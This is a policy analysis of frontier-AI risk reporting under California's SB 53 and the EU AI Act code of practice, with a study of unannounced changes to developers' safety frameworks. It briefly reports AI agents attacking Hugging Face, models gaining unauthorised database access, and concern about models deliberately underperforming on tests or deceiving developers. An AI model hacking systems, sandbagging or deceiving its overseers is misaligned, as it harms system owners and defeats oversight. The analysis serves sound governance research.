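Only the last item requires a number. A developer could answer the other three in general terms, and an official would get less evidence of capability from this short list than from the full 15 questions. The short list omits test scores and the results of attempts to defeat the monitoring.

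Even a full answer would be hard to check. Charnock and colleagues accept that a developer could understate its risks if no outsider had access to its internal models. They think developers have only weak incentives to mislead, because regulators can later compare their claims with the published safety framework. That argument is weaker for the California summaries than for public reports, because only a few officials can read a summary and compare it with the framework, and they have no access to the models. Outside evaluators can check more when companies give them access. Charnock and colleagues cite a 2026 exercise in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave the testing organisation METR access to their most capable internal models. SB 53 doesn't require anything similar.

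### The office that receives the filings

Cal OES works mostly on wildfires, floods, earthquakes and the 911 telephone system. At a budget hearing in March 2026, its acting director, Tina Curry, talked mainly about recovery from the Los Angeles fires, delays in federal disaster money and the replacement of the 911 network (transcribed in CalMatters, *Senate Budget and Fiscal Review Subcommittee No. 5*, 2026). Cal OES also houses the California Cybersecurity Integration Center, which hosts the web portal for SB 53 filings. The center's experience with cyber threats makes it a plausible recipient of reports on AI hacking, but it is less obviously suited to reports on biological weapons or on models that deceive their developers.

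The governor's proposed budget for 2026–27 would give Cal OES two positions, out of 1,914 in the whole office, and $618,000 a year to set up and run the SB 53 reporting channels (Senate Budget and Fiscal Review, *Subcommittee No. 5 Agenda*, 2026). The Department of Justice, which enforces SB 53, would get eight positions and $2.2 million. The fiscal year began six months after the law took effect. Committee staff noted that, because of late amendments, the estimates legislators saw did not include the cost to Cal OES.

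Two people could read a few short summaries every quarter, but they could not test a model, and they would need help from specialists if a developer sent a hundred pages of results on virology and software exploitation. State offices and the companies they oversee are hiring from the same small group of experts. Cal OES has recruited at least one of them, Michael Chen, who worked on a report by the Carnegie Endowment while at Oxford. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), which he co-wrote, lists Cal OES as his employer. Cuéllar, who co-led Newsom's working group and also helped to write the Carnegie report, has gone to Anthropic.

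Few details of the filings are public. Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* page has instructions for submitting an incident report or an internal-use summary, but does not give the number of filings or name the developers that have made them. The law does not require Cal OES to publish either. Legislators might learn more by asking at a hearing. A list of which developers had filed and when would reveal no trade secrets.

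### Redactions and false statements

Developers may redact the documents they publish under SB 53 where necessary to protect trade secrets, their own cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe what they removed and why, as far as the reasons for the redaction allow, and keep the unredacted version for five years. This partly solves a problem with voluntary system cards, which can leave out information without explanation.

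However, the rule applies only to text that the developer has written and then removed, so a developer that writes a two-line summary has no redactions to explain. The law also gives officials no special power to see the unredacted version. SB 1047 would have let the Attorney General request it, but under SB 53 the Attorney General would have to rely on general powers of investigation.

SB 53 also bars frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or their management of that risk. Large developers are also barred from making such statements about whether they have followed their own frameworks. The ban is not limited to formal reports, so it could in principle cover a blog post or an executive's interview. An exception covers statements that were both made in good faith and reasonable in the circumstances, so an honest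 belief is not enough if the developer had no sound basis for it. A company that tested a model in good faith with the best methods available, and missed an ability that appeared later, should qualify for this exception.

The word "misleading" may be the law's best tool against selective reporting. Suppose a developer ran a hacking test twelve times with different set-ups and reported only the one in which the model scored lowest. The report could mislead even if every sentence in it were true. Unlike the regulator in Milgrom's model, however, the Attorney General cannot detect omissions without seeing the developer's records or hearing from someone who has.

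The Attorney General can ask a court to impose a civil penalty on a large frontier developer of up to $1 million per violation, depending on how serious it is. The same cap applies to late or missing documents, false statements, unreported incidents and breaches of the developer's own framework. It equals 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for the smallest of these companies and far less for the largest. Legislators had considered a cap ten times higher. Smaller frontier developers must publish the short transparency report, report incidents and avoid false statements, but SB 53 sets no fine if they fail to. Only the Attorney General can seek the penalties. Private parties cannot sue a developer for breaking the reporting rules, although whistleblowers can sue over retaliation, according to the National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes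 New Compliance Frameworks* (2026).

### Employees as a second source

Employees who ran the tests know which results the developer left out. SB 53 protects them from retaliation if they report concerns to the Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague with power to investigate. They need reasonable cause to believe that the developer has broken SB 53 or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel, give monthly updates to anyone who uses it, and share employees' reports with directors and officers every quarter.

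In court, the employee must show that the disclosure probably contributed to the punishment. The developer must then prove, by the higher standard of clear and convincing evidence, that it would have taken the same action anyway. This substantially protects the people the rule covers.

SB 53's new whistleblower rights cover few people, because they belong only to employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who worked on training would probably not qualify, and the September amendments removed contractors, who may include the outside testers a developer hires. Winshell called the result an illusion in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (2025). That goes a little too far, because an older California law still protects employees in general when they report suspected violations of law. Under that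 law, the engineer could report that the company had published a false risk summary. Employees outside the new rights still lack protection when they report dangerous conduct that breaks no law, and there could be many such cases because SB 53 sets few substantive safety rules.

The law's whistleblower protections don't list journalists, or Cal OES itself, among the recipients to whom employees can make protected disclosures. An employee can report a problem with an internal-use summary to the Attorney General, whose staff may never have seen the summary.

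### Hypothetical risks and enforceable promises

Two industry groups, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, opposed the bill, and the California Chamber of Commerce and two technology associations opposed it unless amended. Anthropic supported it. A common industry objection to laws of this kind is that companies will spend effort on hypothetical risks. No AI model had killed 50 people or caused $1 billion of damage when the bill passed, while fraud, deepfakes and privacy violations were already hurting people. Safety staff who write reports about an engineered pandemic are not working on those harms. The Assembly committee described a dilemma between acting on thin evidence and waiting until it was too late.

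The cost is probably modest, since the leading developers already wrote frameworks and system cards. The risks also look less hypothetical than they did in 2025. Ziosi et al. note that models have since found and exploited unknown software flaws and gained unauthorised access to databases. But the state concluded that the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents did not meet SB 53's threshold for an incident report (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). This supports a different version of the objection, that the law describes harms so extreme that it can miss the serious events that actually happen. Ziosi et al. want California to ensure that the government receives enough information about such events, and the state proposed further legislation in November 2026 (Varona, 2026, *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework*).

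Supporters reply that SB 53 turns public promises into enforceable ones. Before 2026, a company that ignored its own safety framework risked bad publicity, but a large developer that does so now is breaking the law. Critics have already accused OpenAI of a breach over GPT-6 Astra. The law doesn't require a regulator able to write technical standards, because each developer writes its own.

SB 53 also gives developers a reason to promise less. If a framework commits the company to at least 50 attempts at each hacking task with safeguards off, an investigator can count them in the test logs. If it commits the company to "appropriate testing", the Attorney General would have to persuade a judge that the testing was inappropriate, probably with expert witnesses on both sides. SB 53 allows the second wording, and a careful lawyer would advise the company to choose it.

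## The EU AI Act and its code of practice: confidential reports to the AI Office

European law requires developers to tell the public less about risk than SB 53 does, but to tell officials much more. Developers that sign the EU's code of practice promise to send the AI Office a confidential Model Report on each of their most capable models, with test results, a description of the methods and samples of the model's raw output. Since August 2026 the office has also had the power to demand documents, test models and seek a fine if a developer refuses to cooperate.

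### Two tiers of duty

Article 53 of the AI Act requires every company that puts a general-purpose model on the EU market to keep technical documentation, tell businesses that build on the model what it can and cannot do, adopt a policy for respecting copyright, and publish a summary of its training data. Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) explains that an open licence can exempt a developer from the first two duties but not the last two.

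The AI Office sees the technical documentation only if it asks. The code of practice provides a standard form for this documentation, which according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) covers the model's size and architecture, its training data, and its use of computing power and energy. An official could use a completed form to check a model's tier, but not to find out whether the model could break into a computer network.

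Article 55 adds duties for developers of models with "systemic risk", which the Act ties to the abilities of the most advanced models and to harm that could spread widely in the EU. These developers must test their models, including by adversarial testing, assess and reduce the risks, secure the models and their physical infrastructure, and report serious incidents. Open-source models are not exempt from these duties.

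The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B is above the EU threshold but well below California's. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will. The developer can then argue that its model doesn't pose systemic risk. The Commission can also classify a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk. The process normally starts with the developer's own count of operations, which the Commission has no routine way to measure.

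These duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025. Developers have until 2 August 2027 to meet them for older models, which include OpenAI's o3, Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4.

### What signing the code changes

The Act states most of its duties in a sentence or two, and the code supplies the detail. Independent experts drafted the code, which appeared on 10 July 2025 in three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament, helped lead the work on the safety chapter.

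Signing the code is voluntary. A signatory can point to it when officials ask how the company complies, although the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* states that following the code is not conclusive evidence of compliance. A company that doesn't sign has the same legal duties and must show in another way that it meets them.

Signatories also get easier treatment. EUbusiness reported that in the first year the AI Office would work closely with developers, particularly those that followed the code. In its July 2025 guidelines, the Commission told developers that did not follow the code that they might receive more requests for information, because the office would know less about how they complied. Article 101 lets the Commission take commitments under the code into account when it sets a fine.

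Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the code's signatories, and Arab48 adds Microsoft. Meta refused to sign, and its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said in July 2025 that the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, so it has to show by other means that it follows the rules on transparency and copyright.

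xAI's partial signature deprives the AI Office of less information about dangerous capabilities than Meta's refusal does, because xAI signed the chapter that contains the Model Report. xAI was late with its model card for Grok 4, but it has now promised to report to the office by the day it releases a new model in this tier. Meta has made no such promise, so the office would have to rely on Article 55 and its own questions.

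### The safety framework

A signatory first gives the AI Office its safety framework. The signatory must approve the framework at least two weeks before the model goes on the EU market and give the office unredacted access within five business days of approval, so the office should have it about a week before release. Later revisions are also due within five business days.

The code fixes more of the subject matter than SB 53 does. Every signatory must assess four risks:

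- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks;
- loss of human control over a model;
- large-scale cyberattacks;
- harmful manipulation of large populations or of people who make important decisions.

Developers must also look for other systemic risks, such as those to public health or fundamental rights. Officials could see that a signatory had never tested for manipulation, whereas a developer's report under SB 53 need not mention a subject missing from its framework. The code's description of loss of control also mentions models that create or improve other models on their own, which SB 53 largely leaves out.

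For each of the four risks, the developer must define measurable tiers based on what a model can do. At least one tier must be higher than any the model has reached. The developer must also leave a safety margin in case, for example, its tests failed to bring out the model's best performance.

The developer still defines the tiers itself. It could set the next tier so far above its current model that no likely release would reach it. The main check is that it must justify its choices to the AI Office.

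The developer must also estimate when it will have a model that passes the highest tier any of its models has reached. It can give a range of dates or a probability distribution, with its assumptions. SB 53 doesn't require such an estimate. Even rough forecasts from each leading developer of when its models will reach a new level of hacking ability would help a government decide how quickly to strengthen its own defences.

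### What goes into a Model Report

Measures 7.1 to 7.5 of the code set out the report's contents. Under Measure 7.1, the developer describes the model's architecture, training and abilities, and how they differ from those of its other models. It lists the versions it will release and supplies the system prompt, the standing instructions given to the model before any user input. It also explains how it uses the model or expects people to use it, including any use in building, overseeing or testing other models. That last item overlaps with the internal-use summaries that Cal OES receives.

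Under Measure 7.2, the developer must argue in detail that the risks of going ahead are acceptable and name the foreseeable conditions under which that argument would no longer hold. It must also explain how it decided to go ahead and whether outside evaluators influenced the decision. The conditions are similar to the fail conditions that McCaslin and colleagues wanted developers to file in advance. For example, if a developer wrote that its case depended on the model being unable to complete a certain network intrusion, and the model later completed it with better tools, the office could hold the developer to its statement.

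Most of the capability evidence comes under Measure 7.3. The developer must supply all test results relevant to understanding the systemic risks, and explain how it ran and scored the tests, which tasks they involved and how it elicited the model's abilities. It must compare the scores with human baselines where these apply, and across versions of the model. It must also compare the risks with safeguards in place to the risks of the fully elicited model. This helps officials judge how much the safeguards reduce the risks, which they can't determine by chatting with the model.

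The standard for elicitation is high, at least as written. Developers must match the effort that relevant attackers could make and try to rule out that the model is deliberately underperforming.

With each relevant test, the developer must attach at least five random samples of inputs and outputs, and more if the office asks. Five samples can catch common faults but often miss rarer ones. If a broken tool spoiled 30 per cent of a model's attempts at a hacking task and so lowered its score, the chance that at least one of five random samples would show the fault is 1 − 0.7^5, or about 83 per cent. If the fault affected only 10 per cent of attempts, the chance would drop to 41 per cent, and the office would need 29 samples for a 95 per cent chance of seeing it. The office must also trust the developer to choose the samples at random, unless it demands all the transcripts.

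The same measure covers safeguards, their limits, and security against theft. It also requires the developer to describe in general terms how it intends to develop the model over the next six months, including with the help of other AI models, and how its future models may differ.

The code requires independent external evaluators to test the model as well, unless it counts as similarly safe to an earlier model or the developer cannot find qualified evaluators after an early search. Under Measure 7.4, the Model Report must include any reports the evaluators have written, and they keep control over whether to publish their findings. The developer must also explain its choice of evaluators or justify using none.

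Evaluators can also tell the AI Office directly what access and resources they received. This is useful because a developer that gave its evaluators three days and a restricted version of the model would have reason to describe the arrangement vaguely.

Measure 7.5 covers anything about the model that changes the broader risks from AI. The code's examples, which a government could not learn about from a product launch, include a new way of making models more capable, training techniques that make it easier to spread a training run over several sites, and reasoning that is harder for humans to read.

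The table compares the Model Report with California's transparency report on the items that a reader needs in order to judge a test.

| Item | SB 53 transparency report | Model Report under the code |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | Not required | Description, plus at least five random samples |
| Model version | Not required for each test | Comparison of scores across versions |
| Elicitation | Not required | Description; effort must match that of relevant attackers |
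| Number of attempts | Not required | Not listed, though the code's examples of sound testing include repeated runs and large enough samples |
| Human baseline | Not required | Required where applicable |
| Threshold | The developer's own | The developer's own, but measurable and with a safety margin |
| Fail condition | Not required | Conditions under which the case for going ahead would no longer hold |

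The code covers the sample questions, elicitation and fail conditions that Reed and colleagues found lacking in the public reports of spring 2025, though its requirement on fail conditions is looser than theirs. Its most surprising omission is the number of attempts, which an official would have to look for in the description of the method or request.

### Deadlines and updates

The Model Report is due by the time the model goes on the market, so officials may get it on the day of release, no earlier than Californians get the public report. The developer can send it up to 15 business days late, about as long as Google took to publish a model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro, if the AI Office considers that it is acting in good faith and it supplies an interim report at once. The interim report has to contain the reasons for going ahead and the changes in the wider risk picture, but not the test results,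 so for up to three weeks the office could have the developer's argument without most of the evidence for it.

The developer may not redact the report unless a national security law requires it to. An American company could therefore have to withhold results that the US government had classified, for example on nuclear weapons. Small and medium-sized firms may give less detail.

A developer must update the report when something seriously undermines its case that the risks are acceptable, such as new tools, a serious incident, a near miss or a better way of testing. If the developer deliberately changes the model, it must finish updating the report before releasing the change. It must also send an updated report on its most capable models at least every six months, unless a model's abilities have not changed or a more capable model will follow within a month.

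Regular updates address a weakness of system cards, which describe a model as the developer tested it at release. A model can become more capable months later when someone gives it better tools, and under the code the developer has to reassess it.

The code requires a Model Report when a developer places a model on the EU market. The office would therefore get no Model Report on a model that a developer kept for its own researchers, although the developer's reports on its other models might give some hints. California's summaries contain little detail, but they cover internal use that the EU report misses.

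### Models judged similarly safe

The code requires less of developers when a new model is no more dangerous than an earlier one. The developer picks a "safe reference model" and must show that it foresees no materially different way for the new model to cause harm, that the new model scores at most negligibly higher than the reference model on lightweight benchmarks, and that nothing else known about the new model would materially increase the risk. The developer can do this separately for each risk.

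If the comparison holds, the developer does not have to use external evaluators or give outsiders free access for testing after release. If it holds for every risk, the developer does not have to provide the six-monthly updates either. The developer must still send the AI Office a Model Report that justifies the comparison.

This is a sensible way to avoid repeating work on a smaller, cheaper version of a tested model, but it has two weak points. First, a model can serve as a reference if it was on the market before the code came out, even if the AI Office never received a Model Report on it. Grok 4, released a day before the code, would meet this date condition. Second, the developer must have no reasonable grounds to think the reference model's risks are unacceptable, but it makes that judgement itself.

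The other weak point is the benchmarks. A developer that relied on the easier version of SecureBio's virology test, on which o3 and o1 tied, could have concluded that o3 was no better at virology than o1. The code requires state-of-the-art benchmarks and a margin for error, which should exclude a test that has reached its ceiling, provided someone notices.

If a reference model later loses its status, the developer has six months to find another or carry out the full assessment.

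### What the public sees

The public sees little of what developers report to the AI Office. Signatories must publish summaries of their frameworks and Model Reports only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks. They can remove sensitive commercial information and anything that would weaken their safeguards. A summary of a Model Report must describe in general terms the results of the risk assessment and the safeguards, but signatories do not have to publish one for a model that counts as similarly safe. SB 53, by contrast, requires a public report for every new frontier model. The AI Act requires only one public document from all developers, a summary of training data, which is mainly useful to copyright holders.

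Outside researchers may learn more from a duty that applies after a model's release. Signatories must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market, the version with the fewest safeguards, and the models' written reasoning where it exists. Developers normally may not delay publication of the evaluators' findings by more than 30 business days, or retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules. This could produce public evidence that the developer neither wrote nor chose, but the developer sets the criteria for selecting evaluators and decides how many are enough.

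### What the office can do with a weak report

The Commission's powers under the Act, which it exercises through the AI Office, took effect on 2 August 2026. Article 91 lets the office demand documents and any other information it needs to check compliance. According to a legal briefing on Mondaq, each request must state its legal basis and purpose, the information required, the deadline and the fines for a false or incomplete answer.

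Article 92 allows the AI Office to evaluate a model itself if a developer's answers are insufficient, or to investigate systemic risks, particularly after an alert from the scientific panel of independent experts that advises it. The office can appoint outside experts and demand access to the model, including its source code. Article 93 then lets the Commission require a developer to comply, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A recall would have little effect on weights that people had already downloaded.

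According to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), the maximum fine under Article 101 is €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The 3 per cent limit therefore applies to developers with a turnover above €500 million. For a developer with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum would be €600 million, compared with $1 million per violation in California.

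Once the office makes a formal request, the Commission can also fine a developer under Article 101 just for giving an incorrect, incomplete or misleading answer. If the office asks in writing how many times a developer ran a test, for example, a wrong number is grounds for a fine. A vague Model Report might break Article 55, but the Commission would have to show that the assessment behind it was inadequate.

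According to its AI Act Service Desk, the European Commission prefers to hold "technical compliance dialogues" with developers first and to use these formal powers where dialogue isn't sufficient. It has held such talks since 2025. They may well reveal more than a formal letter would, since engineers can explain results to other engineers, but like the Commerce Department's 2024 pilot survey, they leave no public record of what officials learned.

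### The first requests, August 2026

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information three weeks after its powers took effect, almost certainly on 24 August. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents model developers and so had reason to see the letters, gives that date in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said in an interview for Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, published on 26 August, that the requests had gone out that week. Mondaq's briefing gives Saturday 29 August, but Virkkunen had already discussed the requests publicly by then. Her LinkedIn post about them that weekend may explain the later date.

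The requests fell into two groups. One group went to some developers of the most advanced models and covered safety and security. The Commission asked how they protected their models from theft by people or by AI, how much access they gave to outside evaluators, how they dealt with safety recommendations from outside, and how they monitored a model's use after release. Virkkunen told Euractiv that some developers did not receive these questions because the Commission had already been in close dialogue with them.

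The other group had questions about copyright. These companies had not published a summary of their training data, or had not answered informal enquiries.

The number of companies in each group is less clear. Euractiv and Mondaq report that more than 30 were asked about copyright. Boursorama's *Après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations à des dizaines d'entreprises* (2026), which carried an AFP report, says the Commission confirmed more than 30 recipients across both subjects, and cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen* gives the same total. These accounts could be reconciled if, as Mätzler describes, there was a single type of request, with additional questions under Article 55 for developers of models with systemic risk. Most recipients would then have been asked about copyright, and a smaller, probably overlapping group would also have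 been asked about safety.

The subjects that Virkkunen listed (security, access for evaluators and monitoring) concern how a model is controlled rather than what it can do. A developer could answer everything on her list without giving any test scores, though the office may have asked about capability in its dialogues instead.

By 11 October the Commission was reviewing replies from more than 30 companies, some of them Chinese, according to Arab48. It had not named the companies, and receiving a request does not mean the Commission has found that a company broke the law. In November it asked OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about that summer's safety incidents.

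It is also unclear what happens to a company that ignores a first request. Mätzler reports that the letters were titled "Simple request for information". According to Mondaq's briefing, ignoring a request about a general-purpose model is grounds for a fine, while Euractiv reports that the Commission can send a second request and fine the company if it still does not answer. Either way, the company must eventually answer, so the practical difference is a few weeks.

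### Self-declaration and the means to check it

In November 2026 three civil society groups, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, published an open letter to the European Council, the body of EU heads of state and government. Two members of the European Parliament and researchers including the computer scientist Stuart Russell joined them. According to Uuk's summary in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026), the letter argues that the most demanding duties depend on developers' own declarations, and that the EU should build the capacity to verify claims about computing power and test results.

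The developer counts the operations that bring its model into the Act's higher tier, sets the risk tiers, runs most of the tests and chooses the outside evaluators. When it claims that a model is similarly safe to an earlier one, it also chooses the earlier model.

The letter's claim is less accurate for information from outsiders. The office receives external evaluators' reports as the evaluators wrote them, and random transcripts limit a developer's ability to select flattering examples. The office also has sources that developers do not control. Mätzler notes that the office has opened a whistleblower tool, a complaints tool, and a reporting channel for companies that build on the models.

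It is unclear whether the AI Office can check the reports it receives. Its AI safety unit has only about 40 people, according to a New York Times report cited in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026), and limits on staff and money have slowed enforcement. That is about 20 times the two positions proposed for Cal OES, but the unit also has far more to read.

The code treats 20 business days as an appropriate period for most evaluations. If the office assigned four people to each of the four listed risks for that long, testing one model would occupy 16 of the 40 people for a month. The office could do this for a few models a year, but not for every release and six-monthly update. The same people also have to read the reports, hold the dialogues and follow up the requests.

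Arab48 reports that Virkkunen considers the EU's tools sufficient and cites the advice of the 60-member scientific panel. The AI Office has appointed a lead scientific adviser to support model testing, and the European Commission has invited bids for technical assistance on AI safety, including one lot for evaluating AI agents. Contractors could add more testing capacity than the office could hire, but many qualified evaluators also work for the developers, so the office would have to manage those conflicts of interest.

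Some governments don't think this is enough. Finland and Estonia told other EU countries that Europe needs an independent capacity to evaluate the most advanced models, according to Calea Europeană's *UE are nevoie de un plan de intervenție în cazul incidentelor grave*, and Hungary asked for a team of vetted, security-cleared evaluators. The open letter called for the Commission to follow up its requests with evaluations and, if necessary, fines and removal from the market, which suggests that the Commission had not yet taken these steps.

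Even a small office could make misreporting risky by repeating only some of a developer's tests. Suppose a developer reported 50 results and had misstated five of them. If the office reran five of the 50 tests at random, it would have a 42 per cent chance of finding at least one false result. With a possible fine of 3 per cent of turnover, that might deter a developer from inventing scores. Rerunning tests would do much less about weak elicitation, because a test that the developer ran badly but described honestly would give the same low score again, unless the office's own testers were better at drawing out the model's capabilities.

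## Safety frameworks that change without notice

Under both SB 53 and the EU code, officials judge a developer's reports against a safety framework that the developer wrote and can rewrite. If a developer reports that a model "did not reach any of our thresholds", an official needs to know whether those thresholds have changed since last year. Anyone who has both versions can compare them, but a framework can run to dozens of pages, and a busy official is more likely to read the developer's own account of the changes.

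*Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) measured how much developers' changelogs and announcements leave out when safety frameworks change. Zhu, a researcher at the Oxford Internet Institute, collected these documents along with 43 versions of the frameworks from the twelve developers that have published one. Seven of the developers had issued more than one labelled version, and Zhu traced 710 commitments through twelve of their revisions.

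### How to count a silent change

Zhu defines a commitment as any statement in which a developer promises to do something, whether the wording is as strong as "must" or as weak as "may". A change to a commitment is material if it alters the commitment's scope, its threshold or trigger, who acts, how strong the obligation is, how much the developer discloses, or what follows from a result. For example, replacing "we will" with "we aim to" is material, but renumbering a section is not.

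For each material change, Zhu asked what somebody who had read only the developer's account would know:

- The change is *announced* if the reader would know that the commitment had changed and in which direction. The account may describe a whole group of commitments, as long as it gives the direction.
- It is *partly announced* if the account mentions the commitment or its group but not the direction or substance of the change.
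- It is *silent* if the account doesn't identify even the group.

The silent revision rate is the share of material changes that the account does not identify. The strict version counts partly announced changes as silent, but the lenient version does not.

Suppose a developer's new framework contains ten material changes. Its announcement describes four plainly, omits three, and covers the other three only by saying that the company has "updated its approach to outside testing", which doesn't tell readers whether it will do more testing or less. The strict rate counts both the vague and the omitted changes, giving 6 / 10, or 60 per cent, while the lenient rate counts only the omitted ones, giving 3 / 10, or 30 per cent.

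Both rates depend on how finely the researcher divides the text. If the three unmentioned changes were in one paragraph and the researcher counted them as one, there would be eight changes, and the strict rate would drop to 50 per cent and the lenient rate to about 13 per cent.

### What developers left out

Eight of the twelve revisions came with some account of the changes. They contained 392 material changes, of which 118 were not announced and another 134 were only partly announced. The strict rate, which counts both groups, is 64 per cent, and the lenient rate, which counts only the unannounced changes, is 30 per cent. Google DeepMind had the lowest strict rate, 48 per cent, for its April 2026 revision, and Microsoft had the highest, 86 per cent, for its February 2026 revision.

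xAI made the other four revisions and published no account of any of them. Zhu left them out of the rate. If their 88 material changes counted as silent, the strict rate would rise to 71 per cent.

Some of the changes bear directly on what governments can learn:

| Developer | Earlier version | Later version | The developer's account |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (2023 to 2025) | Will continue to enable external research and government access | May use third-party evaluators at its discretion | None of twelve changelog items mentions it: silent |
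| Google DeepMind (2025) | Threshold for AI speeding up AI research gives doubling as an example | Same threshold without the number | The company had "sharpened" its definitions: partly announced |
| Microsoft (2025 to 2026) | Discuss improvements to the framework every six months | At least every twelve months | "Adjusting the update cadence" to fit regulation: partly announced |
| Meta (2025 to 2026) | Do not release a high-risk model | Release it if safeguards bring the risk down | The changelog states the change: announced |

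Microsoft's change is awkward for supporters of regulation because the legal minimum in the EU code, one review every twelve months, seems to have replaced a stricter voluntary practice.

Of the changes to existing commitments, 75 per cent weakened a commitment, removed it or moved it to another document. The share is just under half if the 173 new commitments are included. Zhu also counted a change as a weakening if it strengthened a commitment in one respect and weakened it in another. Without these mixed cases, the 75 per cent figure drops to 70.

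On the strict reading, which counts partly announced changes as silent, 70 per cent of weakenings were silent, against 52 per cent of strengthenings. On the lenient reading, which doesn't, the rates are almost equal, at 33 and 30 per cent. Developers alluded to most of their weakenings, but they made clear that a change was a weakening less often than they made clear that one was a strengthening. Zhu doesn't infer that developers meant to hide anything, since the people who write changelogs may be more interested in what they added.

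Longer accounts of changes were hardly more complete than short ones. Accounts with more separate items did somewhat better, and redlines, which mark every edit between two versions, did best. Anthropic has published redlines for five of its eight revisions. As a check, Zhu traced the one from version 3.0 to 3.1 of its policy. It marked all five material changes, while the changelog and version notes together omitted two of them on the strict reading. Anthropic (2026) had described the revision as two minor clarifications and some "smaller edits for style and clarity". Zhu coded four of the five changes as weakenings.

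### How far to trust the figures

Zhu, who held the hypothesis, also wrote the coding rules and made the final decisions. Claude, Anthropic's model, helped with the first round of coding, and Claude models also checked that coding. No other human coded the changes independently. It is also a little uncomfortable that a model made by one of the companies under study helped judge them all.

The weakest part of the study is its distinction between announced and partly announced changes. When two other Claude models coded a sample of 50 commitments, their agreement with Zhu on this fell below the usual minimum for even tentative conclusions. The lenient rate, initially 53 per cent, also changed a good deal when Zhu re-examined the disputed cases, while the strict rate only fell from 67 to 64 per cent. When Zhu counted changes by section of the document instead of by commitment, the strict rate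 was 49 per cent and the lenient rate 20 per cent.

Eight revisions are too few to rank companies or types of changelog, and there is no comparable figure for other industries. The individual findings are more reliable than the percentages, because Zhu published both versions of every passage, and anyone can check whether OpenAI's changelog mentions government access.

### Anthropic drops a pledge

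Anthropic published the first framework of this kind in 2023. Its largest revision, version 3.0, took effect on 24 February 2026. Under version 2.2, if a model in training reached the abilities that called for stronger security, Anthropic would pause training until that security was in place.

Under version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), whether Anthropic delays a "highly capable" model depends on its competitors. A highly capable model is one that could fit two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 pace into one. If Anthropic has clear evidence that nobody else will soon have such a model, it promises to delay its own until it can argue strongly that it has contained the risk, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If every competitor with such a model can argue strongly that it has contained the risk, Anthropic promises to delay until it matches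 their precautions.

Anthropic's old pledge was less binding than many people thought. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, point to a footnote that let the company lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass the same threshold without equivalent safeguards. They argue that Anthropic gave the impression that the promise was binding and did not correct it.

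Anthropic published no redline for version 3.0 of its safety policy, although it did for the revisions immediately before and after. In the policy, Anthropic promises to record the differences between versions in its changelog. Its entry for 3.0 describes the version as a comprehensive rewrite and links to a blog post for the details.

Zhu's comparison found 86 material changes, of which 56 weakened, removed or relocated a commitment, 4 strengthened one and 26 were additions. Of the 86, 58 were silent on the strict reading and 27 on the lenient one. Zhu counted the removal of the pause commitment as announced because the post explains why Anthropic was loosening its unilateral commitments, though it never uses the word "pause". One silent change removed a promise to keep a list of further capabilities that might need stronger safeguards. Williams and Freund, probably describing the same deletion,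 noticed that references to cyber operations, which Anthropic had listed as under "active assessment", had been removed without explanation.

Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the rewrite. Its tests could no longer show that a model's biological risk was low, but they could not show that it was high either, so crossing a threshold had not persuaded other companies or governments to act. Governments had moved slowly, and the strongest safeguards might be impossible for one company alone. Anthropic argued that it could have defined the higher levels so that they were easy to meet, but that this would have defeated their purpose. The policy adds that if careful developers paused alone, the least careful would set the pace.

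Williams and Freund find much of this persuasive. They add that the old rules gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, since doing so could trigger a very costly pause. This matters a great deal to a government, because a developer that loses a lot by reporting a dangerous capability may be slow to find one. But they also note that an actual pause would have been a credible warning, which a published report of high risk is not, and that other companies may weaken their promises without adding Anthropic's new reports. Zvi Mowshowitz is a sharper critic, but in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* he still thought it better to break the commitments officially than silently later. He has a point about the pause, but few readers of the blog post would have learned about the missing list.

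### The framework that counts in law

Anthropic calls its Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary and handles legal duties in a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework. According to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025), the framework's first version, published on 19 December 2025, covered cyberattacks, biological and nuclear threats, and loss of control. The framework therefore still covered cyberattacks after they disappeared from the voluntary policy. If Anthropic is right to treat the two documents as separate, dropping the pause pledge did not change its SB 53 framework, and California's rules on revising frameworks did not apply.

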